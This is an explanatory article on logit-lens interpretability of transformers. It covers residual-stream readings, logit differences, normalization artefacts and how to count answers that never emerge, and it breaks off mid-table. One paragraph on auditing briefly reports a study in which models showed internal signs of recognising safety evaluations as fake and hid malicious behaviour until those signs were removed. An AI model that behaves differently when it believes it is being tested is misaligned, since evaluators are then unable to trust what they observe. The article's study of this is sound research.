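# Telling an Absent Answer from a Late-Forming One in Logit-Lens Readings of Transformers

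## What the logit lens reads, and five explanations for a missing answer

The logit lens is a method for reading a language model's intermediate predictions. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, passes its input through a stack of layers and converts the last layer's output into a prediction. The logit lens applies that same conversion after every layer, so researchers can follow how the answer develops. Often the final answer becomes the top prediction well before the last layer. In other cases it appears only in the last few layers, or never, and the readings alone don't show why. The model may not have computed the answer yet, or it may hold the answer in a form or place that the lens does not read.

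### From text to prediction

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word "Colosseum" takes four of them in the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*, their paper on a browser tool for inspecting models. For each token the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019). Every layer computes two updates to that vector. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms what the token's own vector already contains. The layer adds both updates and passes the sum on. This running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write its state after layer $\ell$ as

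$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector. Because layers only ever add, whatever one layer writes stays in the sum until another layer writes something that cancels it.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector, which is called normalization. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2), to give every token a score called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. The model does this at every position in the prompt to predict the next token. The answer to a question comes from the last position, called the answer position. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the state at an early token cannot depend on later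 tokens.

### The lens and the heatmap

Applied to an intermediate state, the lens is simply

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, set this beside the model's real output, written out from the same layer:

$$\mathrm{Output} = W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} F_k\Big)$$

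Here $F_k$ is everything that layer $k$ adds. The lens is the same expression with the later additions set to zero, so *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the reading as the model's prediction on the assumption that nothing more enters the residual stream. Since later layers always add more, a reading at layer 20 measures how close the state already is to one that the unembedding could decode into the answer, not what the remaining layers will do with it. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) prefers the plain lens to trained alternatives because its experiments are meant to measure closeness to a direct readout.

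The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 post titled *interpreting GPT*. Applied to the 48 layers of GPT-2, the lens sometimes gave nonsense in the earliest layers, then shallow guesses of the right part of speech, then better guesses that settled into the final output. After "an aut", for example, an early reading was "oreceptor" and a later one was the correct "oregressive". In most cases, the candidates had narrowed sharply by the middle of the network. In one exception, the prompt contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated its first three words. GPT-2 correctly continued with "plasma", but that token ranked low at the answer position until the very last layers. nostalgebraist also cautioned that the activations probably hold information that no list of token scores would show.

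Researchers usually show these readings as a heatmap, with token positions on one axis and layers on the other. Each cell shows the top token and is shaded by its probability. For example, a hypothetical 32-layer model might correctly continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". In the row for "in", the answer position, the early cells might hold word fragments, the middle ones "the" and "a", and "Paris" might appear at layer 29. The pattern is easy to reproduce. An online tutorial, *The logit lens*, lets readers run the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B on "The capital of France is" and see "Paris" rise in rank only in the late layers. What did the hypothetical model have at layer 20, before "Paris" appeared?

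### Five explanations

The answer may be *absent*, meaning that the model does not compute it at any layer or position. For example, a small model asked for the architect of a village hall may give a common surname, with no trace of the right one anywhere in the run. A model that outputs "Paris" must have computed it somewhere, so absence is a possible explanation only when the answer is also missing from the final output. Absence is the hardest explanation to establish, because a method can fail to find an answer that is there. Barez and colleagues make this point about probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a label from internal states. A probe's low accuracy may mean that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to extract it.

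The answer may also be *late-formed*. For example, the model may represent the Eiffel Tower and the relation "is in" by layer 20 but combine them into "Paris" only at layer 28. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found a process of this kind in GPT-2 and in the 28-layer GPT-J. For each model, they took about 1,200 factual prompts that it completed correctly and blocked attention from the answer position to chosen tokens over a window of layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which carry the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, and did so at earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the answer position before the subject's information does. In about 70% of predictions, attention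 in the upper layers then extracted the answer. Where recall works like this, an early reading at the answer position misses the answer because it has not yet formed there.

The answer may also sit at another token position. For example, the state at "Tower" may hold "Paris" while the state at "in" does not. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 XL with 1,000 factual statements. They added noise to the subject's tokens, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored single states by copying them from an undisturbed run into the noisy one, a form of activation patching. Restoring only the state at the last subject token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. They called this the early site, to distinguish it from a late site at the final token just before the prediction.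 *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same two sites in four models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

Finding the answer at the early site, the last subject token, does not show that the model has answered the question. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding there and found that, in the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject, such as "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor" for "Iron Man". Lincroft and colleagues read the state at "Tower" at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and found "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. But "Tower" comes before "is in", and the model attends only to the current and earlier tokens, so this state would be the same if the prompt went on to ask for the tower's height. "Paris" is there as one association among many. *Predicting Linear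 Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) supports this by showing that, for some relations, a readout estimated from subjects in a neutral prompt already ranks the model's eventual answer highly.

A different possibility is that "Paris" is present at the answer position by layer 20 but *hidden from the lens*, because it lies along a direction that the unembedding does not map to "Paris". The original post shows how this can happen by describing a model that does exactly what GPT-2 does, except that each layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way. The model would lose no information, but the lens would print gibberish. nostalgebraist guessed that ordinary training discourages such rotations, since layers that only add to a running sum tend to keep the same coordinates. That seems to hold well enough in GPT-2, but it does not hold in some other models. Belrose and colleagues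 report that the lens works poorly on the GPT-Neo and BLOOM model families, and that on one passage it gave no interpretable prediction for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), for example, traces how a model moves from "best of times" to "worst" by decoding what individual components write into the residual stream. Under the plain lens, the relevant components appear only at layers 9–11. Under the tuned lens, which first applies a trained correction for each layer, a component at layer 3 already promotes "worst", and one at layer 5 decodes to "opposite". This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the correction is trained to imitate the model's final output, and an early "worst" could partly reflect what the correction has learned to predict.

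Finally, the answer may have been present and then *suppressed*. For example, layer 20 might favour "Paris", but later layers lower its score and the model outputs "London". Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that this happens when models count letters. They gave twelve models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with right answers spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from random guessing, as if the answer were absent. Yet they report that early and middle layers encode the letter information, and that MLPs in the last two layers, sometimes with attention heads in the final one, lower the right count's score. However, their patching used only prompts where the model already favoured the right count over its rivals, so it identifies components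 that work against the right answer but doesn't establish that they cause the failures.

If the answer is absent, the other four explanations are ruled out by definition. Most of those four can occur together, but an answer that first forms at layer 28 cannot have been hidden at layer 20 of the same position, even though late formation and hiding produce the same heatmap. Factual recall seems to combine storage at the subject token with late selection at the answer position, and which label fits depends on whether an association counts as the answer before it is selected. An answer can also be hidden first and suppressed later, in which case it never appears in any cell and the heatmap looks the same as one from a model that had no answer.

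### Decodable, usable, used

Much of the confusion over missing answers comes from conflating three questions: whether an observer can decode the answer from a state, whether the model's later layers can use it, and whether the output depends on it. The logit lens tests only the first, and only with one decoder, the model's own unembedding.

Decoding is the weakest of the three claims. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) uses a small example to show that a model can answer wrongly even when the right answer is perfectly decodable. Let the right answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let a model give answer 0 a logit of 0 and answer 1 a logit of $Z-2$. The second logit is always −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0 and is right half the time, but $Z$ can be read from the second logit without error. Real models show a related gap during training. In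 *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a probe could tell from the states of Pythia-6.9B, after only 512 training steps, whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, when the model's own unembedding did not yet express it.

To find out whether later layers can use a state, researchers copy it into a different run. Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 state at "Tower" into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the output changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Later layers can evidently use that state, at least in that prompt. To find out whether the original run's output depended on the state, researchers need a removal test. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one that Elazar and colleagues devised in 2021, in which researchers find the direction from which a probe decodes a feature, delete that direction, and measure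 how much the model's performance drops.

The drop can be close to zero. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined models that process nested brackets. Probes could decode the nesting depth, the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, and which open bracket had to close next. Deleting the directions for depth and distance barely affected performance, while blocking attention to the bracket due to close next made it collapse. The two interventions differ in kind, so their effects are not strictly comparable, but the depth and distance result still clearly shows that a probe can decode information the model doesn't need to perform well.

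Confusing these questions leads model auditors into two opposite errors. Barez and colleagues observe that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, so a claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge has to rest partly on its internals. An auditor who takes a blank heatmap as evidence of absence may certify that a model lacks knowledge it holds in another form. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study using a different lens, found words such as "fake" and "fictional" at intermediate layers during safety evaluations. Removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that was otherwise hidden. The other error is to assume that everything a probe can decode affects the model's behaviour.

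The same distinction matters for choosing where to intervene. An absent answer has to be supplied through the prompt or training, whereas a suppressed one calls for changes to the layers that suppress it. Even when the information is present, the layer where it is easiest to read may be the wrong one to change. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) tried to shift the emotion that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B expresses by adding a vector at a single layer. Probes read the emotion best at layer 27, but adding the vector there had no more effect than adding a random one. The vector worked best at layer 19, four layers before the emotion word typically entered the lens's top 50.

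## How logit differences are computed layer by layer, and what distorts them

A heatmap of top tokens shows only the highest-ranked token in each cell, so it misses changes such as "Paris" climbing from rank 900 to rank 2 between two layers. Researchers therefore often plot a logit difference against the layer. This is the answer's logit minus the logit of a chosen alternative, such as "Rome". A positive value means the answer ranks above that alternative in the readout.

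### The formula and its parts

A token's logit is the dot product of its row in the unembedding with the normalized state. The logit difference at layer $\ell$ therefore takes a single dot product:

$$m_\ell = (w_a - w_b)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Here $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows for the answer and the alternative. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen et al., 2026) reports such a difference for Qwen3.5-2B on the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", with "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect". The subtraction cancels whatever the two rows have in common, so a change that raises every logit by the same amount does not affect the difference.

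In many models, normalization divides the state by its root mean square, a measure of its overall size written here as $s_\ell$, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Folding the gains into $w_a - w_b$ gives one fixed vector $d$, the difference direction. Since the state is a running sum, the reading splits into one term per layer:

$$m_\ell = \frac{d\cdot h_\ell}{s_\ell} = \frac{1}{s_\ell}\Big(d\cdot h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} d\cdot F_k\Big)$$

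where $F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds. Researchers can split each $F_k$ further into its attention heads and its MLP. The result is called direct logit attribution, which *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes as an extension of the logit lens to single components. It can even divide a head's contribution among the tokens that the head attended to.

The model's real final difference, written out from the same layer, is

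$$m_L = \frac{1}{s_L}\Big(d\cdot h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} d\cdot F_k\Big)$$

The lens sets the second sum to zero and uses $s_\ell$ in place of $s_L$. Both substitutions can mislead.

### Three models that read zero

Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates, there is no normalization, and the difference direction is (1,0). The reading is then the first coordinate. At the answer position, Model A's residual stream is (0,3) before the last layer, which changes it to (3,3). Model B's is (0,0) before the last layer, where attention copies in (3,0) from another token. Model C's is (0,0) throughout.

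| Model | State before the last layer | State after it | Reading before | Reading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0,3) | (3,3) | 0 | 3 |
| B | (0,0) | (3,0) | 0 | 3 |
| C | (0,0) | (0,0) | 0 | 0 |

A and B have the same curve, and direct logit attribution doesn't separate them either, because it assigns the last layer a contribution of 3 in both. Yet the information needed for the answer was already present at the answer position in A and absent there in B. C also reads zero before the last layer. Its final value is different, but that is visible in the output without a lens.

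Even for A, we can't tell from the numbers what the 3 represents. If the second coordinate encodes the finished answer in a form that the unembedding doesn't read, the answer was hidden from the lens. If it encodes information used to compute the answer, such as the identity of the tower, the answer formed late, in the last layer.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a real case that partly resembles model A. Gao and Gao gave Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, prompts with twelve labelled sentences followed by an unlabelled one. The labels could be arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", so the model had to infer from the examples which label went with which kind of sentence. The separate contributions added up to the model's own logit difference with a mean error of 0.045 nats (the natural-logarithm units that logits use). On average, the right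 label led by 0.68 nats. Attention in layers 30–35 contributed 0.66 nats and attention in layers 21–29 only 0.14, while the late MLPs subtracted 0.11.

Heads in layers 21–29 had already collected the labels from the examples, although these figures suggest that the answer arrives in layer 30 or later. To test the heads' role, Gao and Gao took a second prompt in which one example sentence belonged to the other class. This change lowered the original label's lead by 1.80 nats when the labels were rare words. Copying the outputs of twenty of these heads from the second prompt into the first lowered it by 1.08 nats. When Gao and Gao also prevented the attention and MLP layers from layer 30 onwards from responding to the copied outputs, the lead fell by only 0.39 nats. Roughly two thirds of these heads' effect on the answer therefore went through later layers, and a lens reading at layer 29 misses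 all of that part. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same blocking did not reduce the effect at all, so how much a reading misses evidently depends on the model.

Zero is also a poor guess for what the later layers will add. Belrose and colleagues point out that if those additions average far from zero, the model may rely on that average as a constant, which the lens leaves out. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, they compared the lens's average prediction over many positions with the model's own average prediction and found them 4 to 5 bits apart at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia-160M and the far larger Pythia-12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

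Individual layers can also be biased towards one of the two tokens. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to fill the gap in sentences such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ___ to run this morning" with "able" or "unable". The attention outputs of layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to push towards "unable" whichever word was right, and those of layers 6, 7, 15 and 22 mostly pushed towards "able". If "able" were the right answer to every test sentence, layer 7 would appear to be computing the answer. Using equal numbers of prompts for each answer fixes this, because a constant push towards "able" then helps on half of the prompts and hurts on the other half.

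### The changing divisor

The divisor $s_\ell$ changes from layer to layer, and the reading changes with it. Suppose the layers so far have contributed 6 along the difference direction. If the state's scale is 2, the reading is 3. If the next few layers add unrelated information and the scale grows to 4, the reading falls to 1.5, even though no layer has removed or contradicted any evidence for the answer. A falling curve is therefore weak evidence of suppression without a check of the undivided value $d\cdot h_\ell$.

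One remedy is to divide every layer's contribution by the final scale. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) does this for prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word, so that the contributions add up to the forbidden word's final logit. The breakdown shows that the MLPs in the last layers raised that logit while attention lowered it, whereas a single curve would have shown only the net result.

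The scale can change a lot. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 Medium the length of the state at the first token jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. A contribution made before the jump would appear about one-seventh as large after it. No other token has a jump this large. The answer position is rarely the first token, so the jump matters more for comparing cells across a heatmap than for following one answer.

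Direct logit attribution has a related problem, because dividing by a fixed scale can credit a layer that did not change the reading. For example, suppose the state is (3,4) and the reading is its first coordinate divided by its length, which gives 3/5, or 0.6. If a layer adds another (3,4), the state becomes (6,8) and its length 10, so the reading is still 0.6. Attribution at the final scale credits that layer with 0.3, half of the total, although removing it would not change the reading. *READ* (2026), a study of attribution in video classifiers, estimates how much this matters. For small changes, only the part of the readout direction at right angles to the state can affect the logit through normalization. The part parallel to the state, which cannot, made up 32–44% of the direction.

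*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* measured the resulting error in GPT-2 Small. Over 1,000 text sequences, it compared each attention head's attributed contribution to the correct token's logit with the actual change in that logit after subtracting the head's output and normalizing again. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average actual effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without normalization, the discrepancy was zero. The experiment used single logits, and the error may differ for logit differences. Gao and Gao's near-perfect sums don't contradict this result, because they show that the contributions add up to the final value but don't test what would happen if one were removed.

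Some neurons seem to work mainly through the divisor. The same study looked at three neurons in GPT-2 Medium's final MLP that have large weights and raise all logits about equally. Raising every logit equally doesn't change the softmax, but because of normalization, these neurons also affect the gaps between logits and therefore the model's confidence. Fixing each neuron at its average value made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect on the version without normalization. A late layer can therefore shrink or stretch every logit difference without adding any information about Paris or Rome.

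The formula also depends on the model's architecture. It suits models that normalize the input to each layer but not the running sum. Older designs normalize the sum after every update, so the state is not a plain sum of contributions, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) had to extend the lens before applying it to a chess-playing network of this kind. Other models, including the Gemma-4 models that He and colleagues left out of their main comparison, pass the final logits through a nonlinear cap, so the difference between two capped logits is not a single dot product.

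### Logit difference, probability or rank

The softmax divides every token's score by the same total, so the total cancels when one probability is divided by another:

$$m_\ell = \ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

A difference of 2 nats means that the answer is about seven times as probable as the alternative, but it gives no information about any other token. Suppose that at some layer the logits are 12 for "the", 5 for the answer "Paris" and 2 for the alternative "Rome". "Paris" is then about 20 times as probable as "Rome", but its own probability is only about 0.1%. A plot of the logit difference would correctly show a clear lead for "Paris" at that layer, and a plot of its probability would correctly show almost nothing.

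Probability also makes steady change look sudden. Suppose the logit difference between the answer and a single competing token rises by 2 at each layer, from −8 to 2. The answer's probability then goes from 0.03% to 0.2%, 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%. On a linear scale, the answer seems to appear in the last three layers, though the logit difference rose by the same amount at every layer. The layer where an answer emerges therefore depends on the measure as well as the threshold.

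Some studies restrict the softmax to the permitted answers. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) asked models to classify news as real or fake by answering A or B, and reported both full-vocabulary and restricted probabilities. In the middle layers, the top token in the full vocabulary was often an ordinary word rather than A or B. The restricted probabilities for A and B still sum to 100% at those layers, so one letter can score high even when both are unlikely in the full vocabulary. With two options, the restricted probabilities carry the same information as the logit difference.

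An advantage of rank is that growth of the state cannot by itself lower an answer's rank, because dividing all logits by the same scale doesn't change their order. But a lead of 0.01 and a lead of 10 give the same rank. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) ranks the four options of a multiple-choice question at every layer and counts how often the right one comes first. Some option always comes first, so about 25% of the answers would be right even at a layer with no information about the right answer.

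The choice of alternative determines what the curve measures. If the alternative to "Paris" is "banana", a rising difference may mean only that the model is about to name a place. A good alternative is a wrong answer that the model could plausibly give. For example, *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave Gemma-2 9B sixteen sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3, followed by a new sum such as 3+3. It tracked the logits of 7, which follows the pattern, and 6, which is ordinary addition. Control prompts contained correct sums. The logits for the two kinds of prompt began to diverge clearly after layer 25. After layer 38, the difference between the logits of 7 and 6 moved sharply towards 7, but only when the examples were shifted. Both answers are numbers of about the same size, so the late change is hard to explain as a general preference for numbers.

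A single pair of tokens can still miss the answer. As He and colleagues point out, near-synonyms and translations have their own rows in the unembedding, so a state may give "pupil" a high logit without giving "student" one. Conversely, "bug" has a single row for both the insect and the software fault. Researchers can instead subtract the average logit of several rivals from the average logit of several acceptable words. The weights on the logits still sum to zero, so anything common to all the rows still cancels.

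Answers of several tokens are harder to compare, because a reading at the answer position covers only the next token. If the answer is "New York" and the alternative is "New Orleans", both begin with "New", so the difference is zero at every layer, whether or not the model's activations encode the right answer. Gao and Gao avoid this at the model's output by scoring each label over its full sequence of tokens. A researcher could sum lens readings in the same way, but the reading for "York" comes from a position where "New" is already part of the input, so it can't show which answer the model had computed before it produced "New".

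### Comparing correct and incorrect runs

Researchers often average these curves over many runs and subtract one group from another, for example correct minus incorrect. This removes any constant preference that affects both groups equally. However, if a run counts as correct when the right token beats its rival at the end, sorting the runs this way guarantees a gap at the last layer. A late gap is also not enough to identify its cause. If the incorrect runs behave like model C, the gap is the same whether the correct runs behave like model A or model B.

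It also matters which answer's probability is averaged. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used the tuned lens to track the option each model finally chose on multiple-choice questions, across five models and eleven datasets. The chosen option's probability rose abruptly at about the same layers in correct and incorrect runs, although it stayed somewhat lower in the incorrect ones. Incorrect answers tended to settle later, but the correlation was weak: it was positive in 97% of model-dataset combinations and below 0.3 in 80% of them. Kim and colleagues conclude that uncertainty has little effect on the layer at which a model settles on an answer, which is fair for the chosen option. In an incorrect run, however, the chosen option is the wrong one, so these curves show how the model arrived at its error but not whether the right option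 was ever the most probable.

Internal states can differ even when their average readings are similar. *LLM Microscope* (2025) trained classifiers on features from lens readings, and these could predict from very early layers onwards whether Llama models would answer correctly. The classifiers may have been detecting how hard the question was rather than whether the model had found the answer. Even so, the readings contained information related to correctness at layers where an average curve can look flat.

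An average can also fail to match any individual run. If the logit difference is +2 in half the runs and −2 in the other half, the mean is zero. Bhattacharyya and Wein found a milder version of this in layers 3 and 5. Among sentences with positive verbs where "able" was the correct answer, the values formed two separate clusters, one for sentences with "so" and one for sentences that combined "not" with "yet". A mean between the two clusters would represent neither, so it helps to plot the distribution as well.

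These problems combine in a null result from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026). Jia and Mu studied whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, affects the answer. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly, corrupted one written step, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. The model followed the error to a wrong answer in 27.8% of 21,238 continuations, ignored it in 45.3%, and corrected it in nearly all the others. Jia and Mu then applied the unembedding to the hidden states and tracked the answer token's logit along the chain. At the second-to-last layer, the mean gap between runs that ignored the error and runs that followed it was 0.017, and the curves looked the same.

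That gap is tiny, since a logit difference of 0.017 within one run would change the odds between two tokens by less than 2%. But Jia and Mu report no spread for it, so the runs may have clustered around one value or varied widely and cancelled out. They also compare one token's logit across two groups of runs, without subtracting an alternative token's logit within each run. Partway through a chain of thought, the next token is usually another word of reasoning, so the answer token may have a low logit there even if the model has already computed its answer.

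Probes on the same model did detect a difference. They identified runs that ignored the error with 79.4% accuracy, 12.2 points better than always guessing the more common class, and runs that followed it with 86.2% accuracy. Part of this accuracy may come from the labels, which another language model assigned. On 198 runs labelled by people, the probe for ignoring the error reached 66.7%, against 60.6% for always guessing that the error was ignored. The probes also combined states from three positions around the corrupted step, so they used far more information than a single token's logit contains.

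Jia and Mu next tried to change the behaviour by adding a steering direction to the residual stream at various strengths. The direction was the one a probe at layer 21 used to recognise error-following runs. Over 11,556 generations, including tests at other layers and with random directions, steering did not reliably turn one kind of run into another, and the probe's direction did no better than random ones. A stronger version with eight directions changed only 14 of 57 error-following runs (24.6%) at its most effective setting, compared with at most 5% for any single direction.

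The lens result supports only the narrow claim that the answer token's average logit at that layer barely differs between the groups. The steering result supports the claim that adding this one direction at the tested layers and strengths doesn't switch the behaviour. Because the direction came from a probe, not the unembedding, steering along it doesn't test the lens reading. Together, the two null results are poor evidence that the runs had the same internal state. The probe results suggest that their internal states differed, and the partial success with eight directions is some evidence that this difference affects what the model writes.

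## Measuring the layer at which an answer appears, and counting answers that never do

Many studies reduce each prompt's curve to a single number, the layer at which the answer appears. This makes it easy to compare thousands of prompts or several models. But the number depends on what counts as appearing. Some answers never appear, even in the model's output, and how a study records them can determine its result.

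### Choosing a threshold

The emergence layer is the first layer at which the answer passes a stated threshold under a stated readout. If the threshold is a place among the top $k$ tokens, the emergence layer is

$$E_k = \min\{\ell : \mathrm{rank}_\ell(a) \le k\}$$

where $\mathrm{rank}_\ell(a)$ is the answer's rank among all tokens at layer $\ell$. Suppose that "Paris" has ranks 900, 7, 60, 9, 14, 4, 1 and 1 over the eight layers of a small model. With $k=10$, it emerges at layer 2, and with $k=1$ at layer 7. If it must enter the top ten and stay there, it emerges at layer 6.

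Changing the readout can matter as much as changing the threshold. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave the 24-layer model Qwen3.5-0.8B questions with two documents that support incompatible answers. For example, one document dated Ireland's independence to 1922 and the other to 1985. For 30 such questions, they measured the layer at which the model begins to favour one document. The median onset was layer 4.5 using the logit-lens difference between the two answers' first tokens, layer 11.0 using a score based on MLP neurons whose activity predicts the chosen document, and layer 15.0 using a measure based only on attention.

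Assefa and Cho infer that the preference between tokens exists before the neurons' signal, and they interpret that signal as a later commitment to one source. That order may be right, but the gaps between the medians are hard to interpret because the three readouts measure different quantities and the paper states no threshold for onset. A logit difference also ignores all other tokens, so a top-ten threshold could give a much later layer for the same run.

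Thresholds that involve several tokens can be stricter than intended. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) tested when a model has gathered the permitted answers to a multiple-choice question by finding the first layer at which the top four tokens were exactly the four option letters. In three of their four models, this layer matched the result of a separate patching test. In Llama 3 8B it came too late, because a lower-case letter sometimes took one of the top four places. The word "neutral" caused the same problem in a sentiment task with the labels "positive" and "negative".

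### Early guesses that later layers revise

A first-entry threshold counts an answer even if later layers replace it. Lincroft and colleagues warn that a token ranked first at layer 10 may not be ranked first at the output, and Gupta and colleagues measured how often such changes happen. They gave four models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and read the top token at each layer with the tuned lens. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens accounted for more than 75% of top predictions at the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. Almost 80% of the first-layer predictions of these frequent tokens had changed by the last layer, as had nearly all the first-layer predictions of rare tokens.

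Gupta and colleagues interpret the common words predicted at early layers as statistical guesses that the model makes before it has gathered enough context. But the plain logit lens mostly gave rare tokens at those layers, so the pattern depends on which lens is used. A trained lens that gets little information from a state would also do best by predicting common words. To test for this, they retrained the lens with the word "the" counting a thousandth as much as before, and "the" was still often the top prediction in early layers. That makes a training artefact less likely, although the test covers only one word.

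The type of word strongly affects when it first appears. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. If an answer begins with "The", its first token may therefore appear early for reasons unrelated to the question. Gupta and colleagues found a similar order of word types when they recorded the last time a token crossed the threshold instead of the first, so the order seems robust, even though the layer at which an individual answer emerges may not be.

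### Answers that never appear

Suppose a researcher gives a 28-layer model ten questions and uses a top-ten threshold. Three right answers enter the top ten at layers 12, 15 and 18 and stay there. Two enter only at layer 28. The other five are outside the top ten at every layer, including the last. If the researcher records layer 28 for those five, 70% of the answers seem to emerge at the last layer, and the mean emergence layer is 24.1. In fact, 20% emerged at the last layer and 50% never entered the top ten. The mean for the five answers that did emerge is 20.2.

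Statisticians call this problem right-censoring. If a medical study ends after five years, a patient who is still alive has a survival time of more than five years, and recording it as five would bias the results. Similarly, an answer that has not appeared by layer 28 has no emergence layer within the model. The comparison is imperfect because every patient eventually dies, whereas an answer the model hasn't learned might never appear, however many layers were added.

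It is therefore safer to report three groups: answers that appear before the last layer, answers that first appear at the last layer, and answers that never appear. A cumulative plot can show the same information if its curve can end below 100%. If more than half of the answers never appear, there is no median emergence layer. It also helps to split the first group by whether the answer is still there at the output, since an answer that appears and then vanishes may have been suppressed.

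Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, used the tuned lens on GPT-2 Small to find the first layer at which the actual next token became the top prediction, for 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. This happened before the last layer for 43.9% of tokens, at the last layer for 3.0%, and never for 53.0%. Counting "never" as "last layer" would have raised the last-layer share from 3% to 56%. While 46.9% of the tokens ranked first at some layer, only 39.0% did so at the output, so about 8% ranked first at an earlier layer and then lost that place.

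Some studies avoid the problem by including only questions that the model answers correctly. Gupta and colleagues did this for factual questions in Pythia-6.9B and found that one-token answers first ranked top at about layer 15, and the first token of multi-token answers at about layer 25. This method leaves no missing answers to misclassify, but its results apply only to correct answers. When they traced factual errors instead, using another language model to identify where each wrong answer ended, multi-token answers no longer needed more layers than one-token answers. The method also makes models harder to compare, because each is measured only on the questions it can answer. For the first token of three-token answers, there were 98 prompts for GPT-2 XL and 353 for Llama 3 8B.

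### The MechLens result

In *MechLens*, Gao (2026) applied a top-ten threshold to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat plausible falsehoods. For 702 of the questions (85.9%), the first token of the right answer never entered the top ten before the last layer of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B. Gao calls this "late crystallization" and concludes that factual knowledge abruptly becomes explicit at the final layers.

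The count shows only that these 702 answers did not appear earlier. Gao assigns layer 28 to every answer that is outside the top ten at every earlier layer, labels the group "final / never", and doesn't report how many of them were in the top ten at the output. So the share of all answers that first appeared at the last layer could be anywhere from 0% to 85.9%.

Many of the answers may well have been missing from the output. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, the same model gave the right option the highest score for only 22% of questions, so it often preferred a wrong answer. This figure doesn't measure how many answers were missing, because the multiple-choice test compares whole answers with each other, while the emergence test ranks a single token against the full vocabulary. Reporting the rank of each answer's first token at layer 28 would show how many were missing, without any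 new experiment.

The same rule affects Gao's comparison of question types. Answers about history, psychology and weather all had an emergence layer of 28.0, with no variation. A category full of missing answers would produce the same result. Answers in the "logical falsehood" category had a mean emergence layer of 22.1. Gao infers that models compute some answers earlier than they recall memorized facts. But the answers' first words may also differ between categories, and the results for determiners and nouns suggest that this alone could shift the emergence layer considerably.

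Gao repeated the measurement on other models. The last column of the table below excludes answers assigned to the last layer. It is approximate because it is calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Layers | First at last layer, or never | Mean emergence layer as reported | Mean for answers that appeared earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 93.4% | 30.8 | 14 |
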